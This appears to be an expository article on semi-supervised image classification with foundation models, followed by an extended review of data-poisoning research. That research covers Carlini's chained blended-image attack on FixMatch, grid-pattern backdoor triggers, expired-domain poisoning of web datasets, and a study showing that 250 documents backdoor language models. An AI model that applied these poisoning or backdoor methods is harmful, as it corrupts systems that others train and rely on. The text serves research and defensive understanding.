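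In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlabelled images help in this situation. They chose six datasets on which CLIP and DINOv2 do poorly without further training, including textures, satellite images, retina scans and driving scenes. They tried two amounts of labelled data for each dataset. To avoid using labels they would not have in practice, they tuned every method with measures computed from unlabelled images.

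When they retrained the whole network, training on the labelled images alone matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. They then froze the network and trained only small additions to it, using two techniques, LoRA and AdaptFormer. This improved both the semi-supervised methods and training on labels alone. The table shows average accuracy over the 12 settings, in per cent.

| Model and technique | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | Self-training with several models |
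|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 61.5 |

FixMatch was worse on average than ignoring the unlabelled images, in all four rows. SoftMatch helped with CLIP but not with DINOv2.

The results varied widely between tasks. FixMatch beat training on labels alone in 18 of the 48 comparisons. It did so in every comparison on satellite images with two labels per class and on indoor and outdoor scenes with six labels per class. In the worst case, on driving scenes with five labels per class, it reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8%.

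The last column shows that unlabelled images can still be useful. In this approach, CLIP and DINOv2 are each trained on the labelled images twice, once with each technique, and the resulting four models each predict a class for every unlabelled image. If three predict "cat" and one predicts "dog", the soft label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. A fresh copy of the foundation model then trains on all these soft labels, with no confidence threshold. The gain depends on having several different models. When a single model was retrained on its own predictions, it did about as well on average as with the labelled images alone, or worse.

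These results conflict with *USB*, where FixMatch, also starting from pre-trained networks, beat supervised training in all nine image settings. *USB* used different networks and datasets and trained for about 200,000 steps, while Zhang, Mai and colleagues trained for 35 epochs. Their tuning method also fell short of the best available accuracy by 2.6 points on average. FixMatch may do better with longer training or better settings, but someone with few labels has no easy way to find those settings.

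Nor do the newer thresholds always win with a pre-trained network. In experiments from November 2026, Jiang and colleagues measured these error rates, in per cent, over three runs:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 31.55 | 27.08 | 21.44 |
| STL-10, 40 | 18.82 | 14.14 | 12.78 |
| STL-10, 100 | 6.01 | 6.55 | 6.18 |
| TissueMNIST, 100 | 55.14 | 57.84 | 57.38 |
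| TissueMNIST, 200 | 53.20 | 54.49 | 53.83 |

FreeMatch was far better than FixMatch on CIFAR-100, but FixMatch had the lowest error on TissueMNIST, a dataset of kidney cell images. A result on CIFAR-100 may therefore not carry over to medical images. The differences on TissueMNIST are about as large as the variation between runs, so they don't show that FixMatch is better for such images.

### Where FixMatch is still in use

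FixMatch is still used in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of to the whole image. Labelling is especially slow there, because someone has to trace the outline of each object. *S5* (2025), a system for segmenting satellite and aerial images, uses FixMatch by default to train on unlabelled images before fine-tuning. FixMatch needed the least memory and time of the methods compared, and the differences in accuracy between them shrank considerably when there was a lot of data. It worked best on a network that had already had some pre-training, and did poorly when training started from random weights.

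In electron microscopy, *μMatch* (2026) combines foundation models with FixMatch, Mean Teacher and the later method UniMatch v2. The threshold was critical, because the model learns little if too few pixels pass. *μMatch* therefore also tests thresholds that rise steadily during training, or fall when the loss stops improving.

For scans of abdominal organs, *ThreshGuide* (2026) replaces the fixed threshold, which often leaves much of the unlabelled data unused and worsens the imbalance between organs. FreeMatch and SoftMatch adapt to the model's predictions on unlabelled scans, but *ThreshGuide* also uses the labelled scans to set a threshold for each organ. Using labelled scans this way makes sense in medicine, where the anatomy in labelled and unlabelled scans is very similar.

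*Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses FixMatch to label a pool of images before choosing which ones to keep for training. It trains FixMatch for up to 100 epochs, applying the threshold only during that training, and then labels every image, however low the confidence.

FixMatch is mainly a baseline in research on new classification methods. *Multimodal Medical Image Classification via Synergistic Learning Pre-training* (2025) compares its method with FixMatch and the four successors described above. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) tests FixMatch at thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and uses validation data to pick the best for each task, because the threshold can substantially affect accuracy.

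### What newer methods do with uncertain images

Several methods from 2026 keep a confidence threshold but no longer discard everything below it. Jiang and colleagues add a small second network that corrects the pseudo-labels of rejected images and estimates which ones are worth using. They tested this with five existing methods in six settings, and it lowered the average error in all 30 combinations. The mean reduction was 1.49 percentage points, but many reductions were smaller than the variation between runs.

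*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to sort images into three groups by confidence. Each group trains its own small LoRA module on a frozen foundation model. Confident predictions become hard labels, as in FixMatch, and those in the middle become soft labels. For the least confident, the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class on the strong copy, so training lowers that probability. Only the module trained on confident predictions classifies new images. The other two can affect its predictions only through the final classification layer, which all three share.

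FixMatch, FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch all start from the classifier's own confidence. *ReCalMatch* (2026) criticises this and adds a separate check that compares images with reference representations of the classes. The criticism matters most when the classifier is confident but wrong. For example, a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.97 gets full weight in FixMatch and FlexMatch, and also in SoftMatch if the model's average confidence is no higher than that.

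## What does an attacker gain when unlabelled data is not trusted?

An attacker can add unlabelled images to the training set without getting past the people who check the labels. FixMatch labels those images itself and trains on any that it is confident about. The attacker therefore needs to find images that will make the model confident in the wrong label.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In studies of FixMatch, the victim usually has a small set of carefully checked labelled images and collects a much larger unlabelled set from the web or third parties. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021), written by one of FixMatch's developers, gives the example of an image classifier trained on a billion pictures scraped from Instagram.

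The attacker can add images to the unlabelled set, but can't attach labels to them or change the labelled images, the training code or the model's weights. Carlini limits the attacker to less than 1% of the unlabelled data, or fewer than 500 images on CIFAR-10. The attacker also wants clean accuracy to stay high, because a drop could reveal the attack.

Supervised learning is harder to attack in this way. Every poisoned image needs a label, and a reviewer would notice a frog labelled "truck", so attackers have to make subtle changes to correctly labelled images. According to Carlini, attackers had to poison about 1% of the labelled data this way to make a model misclassify one chosen image, while his own attack required poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data.

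Researchers disagree about how much the attacker should be assumed to know. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, assume much less than Carlini does:

| What the attacker knows | Study | Starting point of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least one labelled image, the algorithm and the type of network | Carlini, main attack | A labelled image, which the model will learn early |
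| The algorithm and the type of network | Carlini, second attack | An image that the model may or may not classify correctly |
| The class names and the algorithm | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Pictures of the target class |

Knowing a single labelled image helps an attacker a lot, because the model will reliably learn that image's label. When Carlini poisoned 0.5% of the data in attacks on FixMatch with CIFAR-10, eight of eight attempts succeeded with a known labelled image and three of eight succeeded without one. An attacker might identify labelled images through a data leak or by probing a model trained on them, but *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) questions whether access to labelled data is a realistic assumption.

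Shejwalkar and colleagues say in their summary that their attacker knows nothing about the training pipeline, but their detailed threat model includes knowledge of the algorithm. This discrepancy may make little difference in practice, because they used the same kind of pattern against five algorithms and mainly varied its brightness. An attacker might therefore need little more than the class names, which are enough to find images of each class, such as pictures of horses for the class "horse".

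### Why not check every image?

Carlini argues that inspecting every unlabelled image, the obvious precaution, would remove the reason for using semi-supervised learning, because anyone able to inspect all the images might as well label them.

He also recognises that rejecting a bad image can be much cheaper than labelling a good one. It may take a medical professional to tell whether a scan shows a disease, but anyone can see when a picture isn't a scan.

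How much time this saves depends on the task. Suppose a glance takes one second and a specialist needs five minutes to label a scan. Glancing at 50,000 scans would take about 14 hours, while labelling them would take more than 4,000. Glancing saves little time with everyday objects, because someone who can see that a picture shows a normal cat has already labelled it. Even at one second each, checking a billion images would take almost 32 years without a break.

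A quick check also catches only the images that look wrong. Carlini's basic attack uses blends of two pictures, which a reviewer could easily spot. When he used an image generator to make more natural in-between pictures, the attack still succeeded in nine out of ten attempts. Shejwalkar and colleagues add a faint grid to ordinary pictures of the target class, so a reviewer who only had to confirm that a picture showed a horse would correctly say yes. In their attack on FixMatch with CIFAR-10, the grid changed no pixel value by more than 20 out of 255.

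Carlini therefore recommends filtering the data automatically first, so that people only have to review a few suspicious images.

### The threshold and hard labels

The confidence threshold doesn't check whether a prediction is right or where the image came from. In the CIFAR-10 threshold experiment by Sohn and colleagues, FixMatch ended training with about 1,700 wrong pseudo-labels above the threshold, even without an attacker. Poisoning 0.2% of the dataset would add only 100 images. The accidental mistakes probably do less harm because they involve many kinds of image, while the attacker's images all push the model in the same direction.

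The threshold does limit the attacker in one way, because poisoned images that are too ambiguous for the model to label confidently don't affect training (Connor and Emanuele, 2022, *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*). The model may also become confident in a class the attacker didn't want. When Carlini attacked without a known labelled image, a blend of two classes sometimes passed the threshold as a third class, and that label then spread to the other poisoned images.

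Hard labels treat the model's prediction of the attacker's class as certain, but the evidence that this helps attackers is weak. In a preliminary test, Connor and Emanuele used the same backdoor attack on FixMatch and on UDA, which uses soft labels. The attack success rate was 99.62% for FixMatch and 59.45% for UDA. But they tried only one target class, and the difference between hard and soft labels above a confidence threshold of 0.95 seems too small to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

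Shejwalkar and colleagues found a similar gap on STL-10, with attack success rates of 92.4% against FixMatch and 57.1% against UDA. On SVHN, the rates were almost equal, at 97.1% and 95.5%. Soft labels alone are not enough to stop a backdoor. The attack also had a 96.8% success rate on CIFAR-10 against MixMatch, which uses soft labels and no threshold, although that test used a brighter grid.

### Feedback and repetition

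The feedback behind confirmation bias probably matters more, because it can spread the attacker's label from one poisoned image to the others. Connor and Emanuele observed a tipping point. The share of poisoned images that the model confidently put in the target class rose steadily, then jumped to nearly all of them. The model had previously been confident that some of these images belonged to other classes.

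An attacker therefore doesn't need every poisoned image to get the right label at first. But the feedback can also work against the attack. When Connor and Emanuele altered the poisoned images too heavily, the model assigned them to several different classes. The trigger then didn't help predict the class, so the model learned to ignore it.

An accurate model can be easier to attack because it labels the poisoned images more predictably. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack on FixMatch was less successful for two CIFAR-10 target classes on which the model's accuracy was only 72% and 65%. Fewer of the poisoned images got the target label for those classes.

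A few poisoned images can have a large effect because training uses them repeatedly. A full CIFAR-10 run draws each unlabelled image about 9,400 times, so a poisoned image has many chances to pass the confidence threshold and can change the model each time it does.

Carlini found that adding the same poisoned image twice worked better than adding it once, because the model trained on it twice as often. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried several copies of fewer images while keeping the poisoned share at 0.2%. This raised the attack's success rate against FlexMatch only from 87.9% to 89.1%, and the benefit depended heavily on the number of copies.

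Shorter training doesn't necessarily help the victim. Connor and Emanuele trained FixMatch for 100,000 steps, less than a tenth of a full run. Each image still appeared about 900 times, and the attacks often reached a stable success rate long before training ended.

### Strong augmentation

Strong augmentation is the biggest obstacle to many attacks, because it can destroy a small trigger. Connor and Emanuele tested square patches in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images. The attack's success rate was 1.37% with a 4 by 4 pixel patch and 94.50% with an 8 by 8 pixel patch.

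Shejwalkar and colleagues saw a similar effect in supervised training. Strong augmentation cut the success rate of a trigger made of small squares from 83.4% to zero, even with 5% of the images poisoned. The success rate of their own trigger, a grid covering the whole image, fell only from 99.8% to 88.9% with 0.2% of the images poisoned.

Attacks can also fail because FixMatch has to assign the target label to the poisoned images itself. Narcissus, an earlier attack, adds a pattern computed to make a model more confident in the target class. It had a 99.5% success rate in supervised training with strong augmentation, where the poisoned images already had the target label, but almost never worked against FixMatch. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even weak augmentation disrupted the pattern too much for FixMatch to assign that label.

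Augmentation may even help the model learn a trigger that survives it. Li, Pan and colleagues' theory suggests that FixMatch learns new features when augmentation hides the ones it has already learned. A grid over the whole picture could become such a feature. If a blank square covers a horse's head, much of the grid is still visible, and the model can use it to predict "horse".

### Can attackers contaminate real datasets?

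Uploading a picture to the web is easy, but the attacker also needs the victim to collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could ensure this for some published datasets.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker can change the images but not the captions, much as in an attack on FixMatch.

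The table shows the minimum share of five datasets that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000, and roughly how many images that represents.

| Dataset | Year released | Share for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.61% | 600 |

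Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying expired domains and recording the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it to match images with captions. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a chosen image to the class the attacker wanted.

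Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker can predict to the minute when each article will be copied. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the website.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. One domain in CC-3M fitted the pattern they were looking for, but its new owner was only showing adverts. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied have since added checks that a downloaded image is identical to the one originally listed. These checks don't help someone who collects new images from the web, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare them with.

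More recent publications also treat poisoned data as a practical threat. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls attacks on web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", although it relies partly on the same research. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns that attackers can upload poisoned datasets for others to use. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets could lead coding agents to run malicious code.

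Some people are already trying to contaminate AI systems with false text. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within months. It also reports that misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AI search summaries often draw on current web pages, so this doesn't show that anyone had poisoned a model's training data. None of these publications documents a real attack on an image classifier trained with FixMatch.

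### Does the share or the number of poisoned images matter?

For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.05% of LAION-400M. That is a smaller share than the 0.1% or 0.2% used in many attacks on FixMatch, but it is about 200,000 images, compared with 100 for 0.2% of CIFAR-10. How practical such an attack would be depends on whether it needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of images.

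The FixMatch experiments don't settle this, because neither study kept the number of poisoned images fixed while changing the amount of clean data. On CIFAR-10, Connor and Emanuele's attack failed when fewer than 300 images (0.6% of the data) were poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack worked best across their tests with 0.2% to 0.4% of the data poisoned, which is 100 to 200 images on CIFAR-10. Adding more made it less effective, because some of the poisoned images then got other labels.

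In one experiment, Carlini halved the number of unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share stayed at 0.1%. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to 51%. He attributes the drop to his also cutting training to a quarter of its original length.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They planted a backdoor in every model with 250 documents, although these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

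This result may not apply to FixMatch. Souly and colleagues could write the output they wanted into the poisoned documents, while an attacker on FixMatch depends on the model to supply the label. It also matters how the length of training is set. Over 2²⁰ steps, FixMatch would draw 50 poisoned images about 470,000 times from a set of 50,000, but only about 4,700 times from a set of 5 million. Extra clean images therefore reduce training on the poisoned ones when the number of steps is fixed, so the poisoned share of the data should matter. If training instead makes a fixed number of passes through the data, as in the ImageNet experiments, each poisoned image comes up just as often in a larger dataset, and the number of poisoned images may matter more.

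## How can unlabelled images make a model misclassify one chosen image?

An attacker can make FixMatch misclassify a chosen image by adding a series of unlabelled images that gradually change from a picture of the class the attacker wants the model to predict into the chosen image. The model learns the correct label for the first image, and that label spreads along the series to the last. On CIFAR-10, Carlini's attack succeeded in seven out of eight attempts with about 50 such images, 0.1% of the unlabelled data.

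Carlini's 2021 paper was the first study of attacks on the unlabelled data in semi-supervised learning. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, and second prize in that year's Internet Defense Prize. In each trial, he picked a random test image and a random wrong class for it. The attack left clean accuracy unchanged in all his experiments.

### A chain of blended images

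Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a truck as a frog. The chain starts with a frog picture from the victim's labelled set and ends with the truck picture. Each image in between is a blend of the two:

blend(α) = (1 − α) × starting image + α × chosen image

Here α is the position in the chain, from 0 at the frog to 1 at the truck. If a pixel's brightness is 200 in the frog picture and 80 in the truck picture, it is 170 a quarter of the way along, 140 halfway and 110 at three quarters. With 50 evenly spaced images, it changes by only about 2.4 levels out of 255 from one image to the next.

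The attacker adds the whole chain to the unlabelled set, including the truck picture itself. Training then goes as follows:

1. The labelled loss teaches the model that the starting image is a frog, which is true.
2. The next image looks almost the same, so the model soon becomes confident that it is a frog too. When its confidence passes the threshold, FixMatch trains on that image with the pseudo-label "frog".
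3. This makes the model more confident about the image after that, and the process repeats along the chain.
4. The pseudo-label reaches the truck picture, and FixMatch starts training on it as a frog. After training, the model classifies that picture as a frog.

Carlini gives two reasons why the label spreads to neighbouring images. A small change to an image usually changes a network's output only slightly, although an attacker can compute small changes that have a large effect. Augmentation also trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same label.

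The blends work like the two extra points that let the dog label cross the gap in the earlier example of labels spreading along a line. Without the blends, the model would probably label the truck picture correctly because it resembles other trucks. The idea comes from attacks on clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups. In those attacks, "bridge" points between two groups make the algorithm merge them.

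The expansion theorem does not protect against this attack, because it limits only the average error. In the earlier worked example, the limit was 4.24% when augmentation could change the class of 0.1% of examples. If a poisoned chain doubled that share to 0.2%, the limit would rise only to 4.48%. One image is 0.01% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a model can misclassify it and stay well within the limit.

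The attacker needs a copy of the exact image that the model will later classify. The experiments don't show whether the model would also misclassify another photograph of the same truck.

### Does the label really spread along the chain?

If this explanation is right, the model should assign the images to the target class in order, starting with the labelled one. Carlini checked this by saving the model's predictions after every epoch of a FixMatch run. At first, the model gave every image in the chain a probability of about 10% for the target class, as expected from guessing among ten classes. After ten epochs, it began to classify the starting image correctly. The blends followed one by one, and the model began to assign the chosen image to the target class around epoch 80. By the end, it classified every image in the chain as the target class.

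That was a single run, but experiments with the spacing of the blends support the same explanation, because the label tended to stop spreading where the images were too far apart. With too few blends near the chosen image, the label spread about 90% of the way along the chain and then stopped. With too few near the starting image, it usually failed to spread at all, but whenever it got past the first quarter of the chain, it spread all the way to the chosen image.

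Spacing mattered most when there were few poisoned images. Carlini tried 11 ways of spacing the blends. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, between zero and seven of eight attacks succeeded, depending on the spacing. With 0.5% poisoned, between six and eight succeeded.

### How often the attack succeeded

The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded for each method, dataset and share of poisoned images. The models had 40 labelled images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 on STL-10.

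| Dataset | Share poisoned | MixMatch | UDA | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN | 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.2% | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| STL-10 | 0.1% | 4 | – | 6 |
| STL-10 | 0.2% | 6 | – | 8 |
| STL-10 | 0.5% | 7 | – | 8 |

Across all methods and datasets, the attack succeeded in 43 of 64 attempts (67%) with 0.1% of the data poisoned and in 58 of 64 (91%) with 0.5%. FixMatch was the easiest to attack, with 20 successes in 24 attempts at 0.1%.

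A 0.1% share was 50 images on CIFAR-10, 100 on STL-10 and about 600 on SVHN, because Carlini used a larger version of SVHN with 604,388 images.

Eight attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Seven successes in eight are compatible with a true rate from about 47% to almost 100% (the 95% confidence interval), and eight in eight with a rate as low as 63%. MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poisoned appears in two of the paper's tables, with four successes in one and six in the other.

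Carlini acknowledges that more trials would have been better. He ran so few because one FixMatch run took 20 GPU hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10. He also reused the same randomly chosen images within each table, which makes the methods easier to compare but means the 64 attempts are not independent.

The CIFAR-10 results for FixMatch may also be somewhat too high because he chose the spacing in the same setting as the main result, FixMatch with 40 CIFAR-10 labels. He tried 11 spacings, eight times each, and used the one that worked best, so part of its lead was probably luck. The results on SVHN and STL-10 are somewhat reassuring, since he didn't choose the spacing on those datasets.

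### Why are some images harder to attack?

Carlini tested how much the choice of images matters by training 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10. He used 40 starting images and 40 chosen images, each set with four from every class, and attacked every combination once. This was the experiment mentioned earlier that used less data and shorter training, and the attack succeeded in 51% of runs.

The 51% success rate may overstate how often the attack caused a misclassification. In 160 of the 1,600 combinations, both images belonged to the same class, so the "target" class was the correct one. If the 51% includes those combinations and nearly all of them counted as successes, the success rate for the rest was about 46%.

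The attack's success depended heavily on the target class but little on the true class of the chosen image. Attacks succeeded in 85% of cases when the target class was bird or cat, but in only 25% when it was horse. Each class had just four starting images, so the difference may be due more to those particular images than to horses in general.

Results varied even more between individual images. The model almost never assigned the target class to some chosen images and nearly always assigned it to others. Some starting images worked with almost any chosen image, and others with very few. Carlini could not explain these differences and could find out which starting images would work only by trying them.

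*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of attacks on labelled data, suggests one possible reason. The researchers trained 100 models on clean CIFAR-10 data and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 images in each class that the models had classified correctly most often and the 50 they had classified correctly least often. Their main attack poisoned 1% of the data by making small changes to correctly labelled training images.

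For pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 94% on the least. For dogs, with only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%. An image that models often misclassify is probably close to the boundary between two classes, so a small change in the model can change its predicted class. Poisoning may not explain the whole gap, though, because a clean model already predicted the attacker's class in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and target class.

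An average success rate over random images therefore doesn't show how widely the rate varies. In another test on images of planes, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 79%. The attack worked every time for 59% of the combinations of image and target class, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

The pattern didn't hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one comparison, the attack succeeded in 66% of attempts on the most consistently classified images and 25% on the least consistently classified. Xu and colleagues think their models had too few images per class to learn properly, which made the measure unreliable. Their experiments also gave the attacker correctly labelled images to alter, so it remains untested whether consistency predicts how well an attack using a chain of unlabelled images works. Even if it does, it would explain only the differences between chosen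 images, not those between starting images.

### What if the attacker doesn't know a labelled image?

An attacker who doesn't know any of the labelled images has to start the chain from a picture of the target class that the model may misclassify. In Carlini's first attempts, the model always ended up giving both ends of the chain the same label, but it was usually the label of a third class.

He improved the odds by also linking the starting image to other images, which made the model more likely to classify it correctly. The table shows the number of successes in eight attempts.

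| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 1% | SVHN, 0.5% | SVHN, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| UDA | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| FixMatch | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

With 1% of the data poisoned, 24 of 48 attempts succeeded, so this attack was less reliable than the main one even with ten times as many poisoned images. In the other 24 attempts, the model still misclassified the chosen image, but gave it a different wrong label from the one the attacker intended. An attacker who only wants a truck not to be recognised as a truck may therefore not need to know any of the labelled images.

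Carlini also poisoned 1% of the data when using the more natural in-between pictures described earlier. That attack succeeded slightly less often, he thinks because the image generator's path between the two images is less direct than a plain blend.

### Are more accurate methods more vulnerable?

Carlini concludes that more accurate semi-supervised methods are easier to poison, so better methods are likely to make the problem worse. His main evidence comes from training ten models with each of seven methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and 0.2% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely worked against four older methods (the Π-Model, Mean Teacher, virtual adversarial training and pseudo-labelling), which were at most about 60% accurate.

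Because the older methods differ from the newer ones in many ways besides accuracy, Carlini also weakened the three newer methods by training slightly smaller models for fewer steps. This reduced their accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and the attack succeeded less often. He suggests that better methods are more vulnerable because they extract more meaning from the unlabelled data.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because shorter training also gives the label less time to spread. In the recorded run, the label took about 80 epochs to reach the chosen image, and Carlini attributes the lower success rate in the 1,600-model experiment to shorter training. The weakened models might have been harder to poison because they trained for less time, regardless of their accuracy.

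He also says he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit recent methods, since he ran most of his experiments on them. He considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple. But he chose the spacing of the blends by testing only FixMatch, which turned out to be the most vulnerable method, so at least one part of the attack was tuned to it.

Results with different numbers of labels complicate the claim further. The table shows successes in eight attempts with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

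| Dataset | Labels | MixMatch | UDA | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| SVHN | 40 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| SVHN | 250 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Carlini considers more accurate methods more vulnerable to poisoning. Adding labels also makes a model more accurate, but on CIFAR-10 it made MixMatch and UDA harder to attack. Carlini therefore treats accuracy gained from extra labels separately, because a model with more labels relies less on guesswork. Extra labels did not change how hard FixMatch was to attack on CIFAR-10, and no method showed a clear trend on SVHN.

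With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch and two of eight against UDA. The two methods had almost the same error rates in the experiments by Sohn and colleagues (about 4.3% and 4.9%), so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Something about how FixMatch uses unlabelled images probably matters too, but so few attempts can't show what it is.

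Carlini also reports that on SVHN the attack succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts against FixMatch and 15 of 24 against MixMatch. He gives these totals when discussing the experiment that varied the share of poisoned images, but they match the results of the one that varied the number of labels. The correct totals for the experiment on poisoned share are 22 and 14, a larger difference. If the two methods were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a gap as large as 20 to 15 would occur by chance about one time in five.

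A better test would attack an older method on a dataset where it is accurate. Mean Teacher had an error rate of 4.35% on SVHN with 250 labels, but Carlini tested the older methods only on CIFAR-10, where Mean Teacher's error rate was about 50%. If the attack also failed against Mean Teacher on SVHN, its success would depend more on the method than on the method's accuracy.

A method's accuracy doesn't closely predict how much accidental contamination harms it, either. In another test, He and colleagues found that without images from unknown classes, SoftMatch was slightly more accurate (45.5%) than FixMatch (44.1%). When they added all the unknown-class images, SoftMatch lost 4.7 percentage points and FixMatch lost 26.5. These images did not come from an attacker, so SoftMatch might still be vulnerable to a deliberate chain.

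In these experiments, the attack worked much better on FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch than on four older methods that were inaccurate on CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that every improvement in accuracy makes a method easier to poison.

### Where the attack failed

When an attack failed, the label had often stopped spreading partway along the chain. After a certain point in training, the model's labels for the blends stopped changing, even if the label had already spread 90% of the way. Carlini doesn't know why.

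He also reports several attempts to improve the attack that didn't work:

- **Calculating the best positions for the blends.** The effect of one image depended on which others were present, so adding or removing images one at a time often led to chains that needed more images than simple even spacing.
- **Using several starting images.** Separate chains to the same chosen image were meant to provide a backup if one broke. For the same total number of images, a single chain always worked better, presumably because its images were closer together.
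- **Adding random noise to the blends.** A little noise made no difference, and more noise made the attack worse.
- **Adding one correctly labelled image of the attacker's own.** None of the versions he tried worked better than picking a good starting image from the existing labelled set.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to use the chain to plant a backdoor. They started with ordinary pictures of the target class and gradually blended in a trigger pattern. The model gave all the poisoned images the target label, but the backdoor's success rate was not high. They suspect that the trigger was too faint in many of the images for the model to learn to associate it with the target class.

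### Later work and pre-trained models

The attack on FixMatch appears to have no full published replication five years after the original paper. An informal GitHub project, *Poisoning unlabeled Dataset for Semi Supervised Learning*, tried the idea on handwritten digits with an older method. With 3% of the data poisoned, the share of 4s misclassified as 9s rose from 2.7% to 47.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. With 1% poisoned, the share rose only to 3.1%.

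Carlini tested one kind of pre-trained model, which he trained on half of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. He gave the attacker its weights, then continued training on the other half with poisoned images added. With the weights, the attacker can calculate a small change to the chosen image that makes the model predict the target class. The chain starts from this altered image, so it is very short and the label spreads quickly.

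This attack succeeded in eight of ten attempts with 0.1% of the data poisoned, about the same rate as the main attack's seven out of eight. Carlini calls it even more effective than the main attack, but the evidence for that is mainly its speed. It assumes that the attacker knows the weights, which is often realistic today because anyone can download models such as DINOv2. But Carlini's starting model had been trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and the result may not carry over to a foundation model trained on millions of other images.

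Pre-training can also remove the opportunity for this attack. If someone adapts a foundation model using only labelled images, an attacker has no unlabelled images to poison at that stage. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this approach often worked better than FixMatch. An attacker could still poison the labelled images. When Xu and colleagues poisoned the labelled images used to adapt a pre-trained network, consistently classified test images were again much harder to attack than the rest.

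An attacker might instead poison the data used for pre-training. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) does this for contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images so other people can build classifiers on it. The poisoned images made classifiers for several different tasks misclassify inputs the attacker had chosen, while accuracy on other inputs remained high. A victim could therefore check every image used to train the classifier and still end up with a poisoned model.

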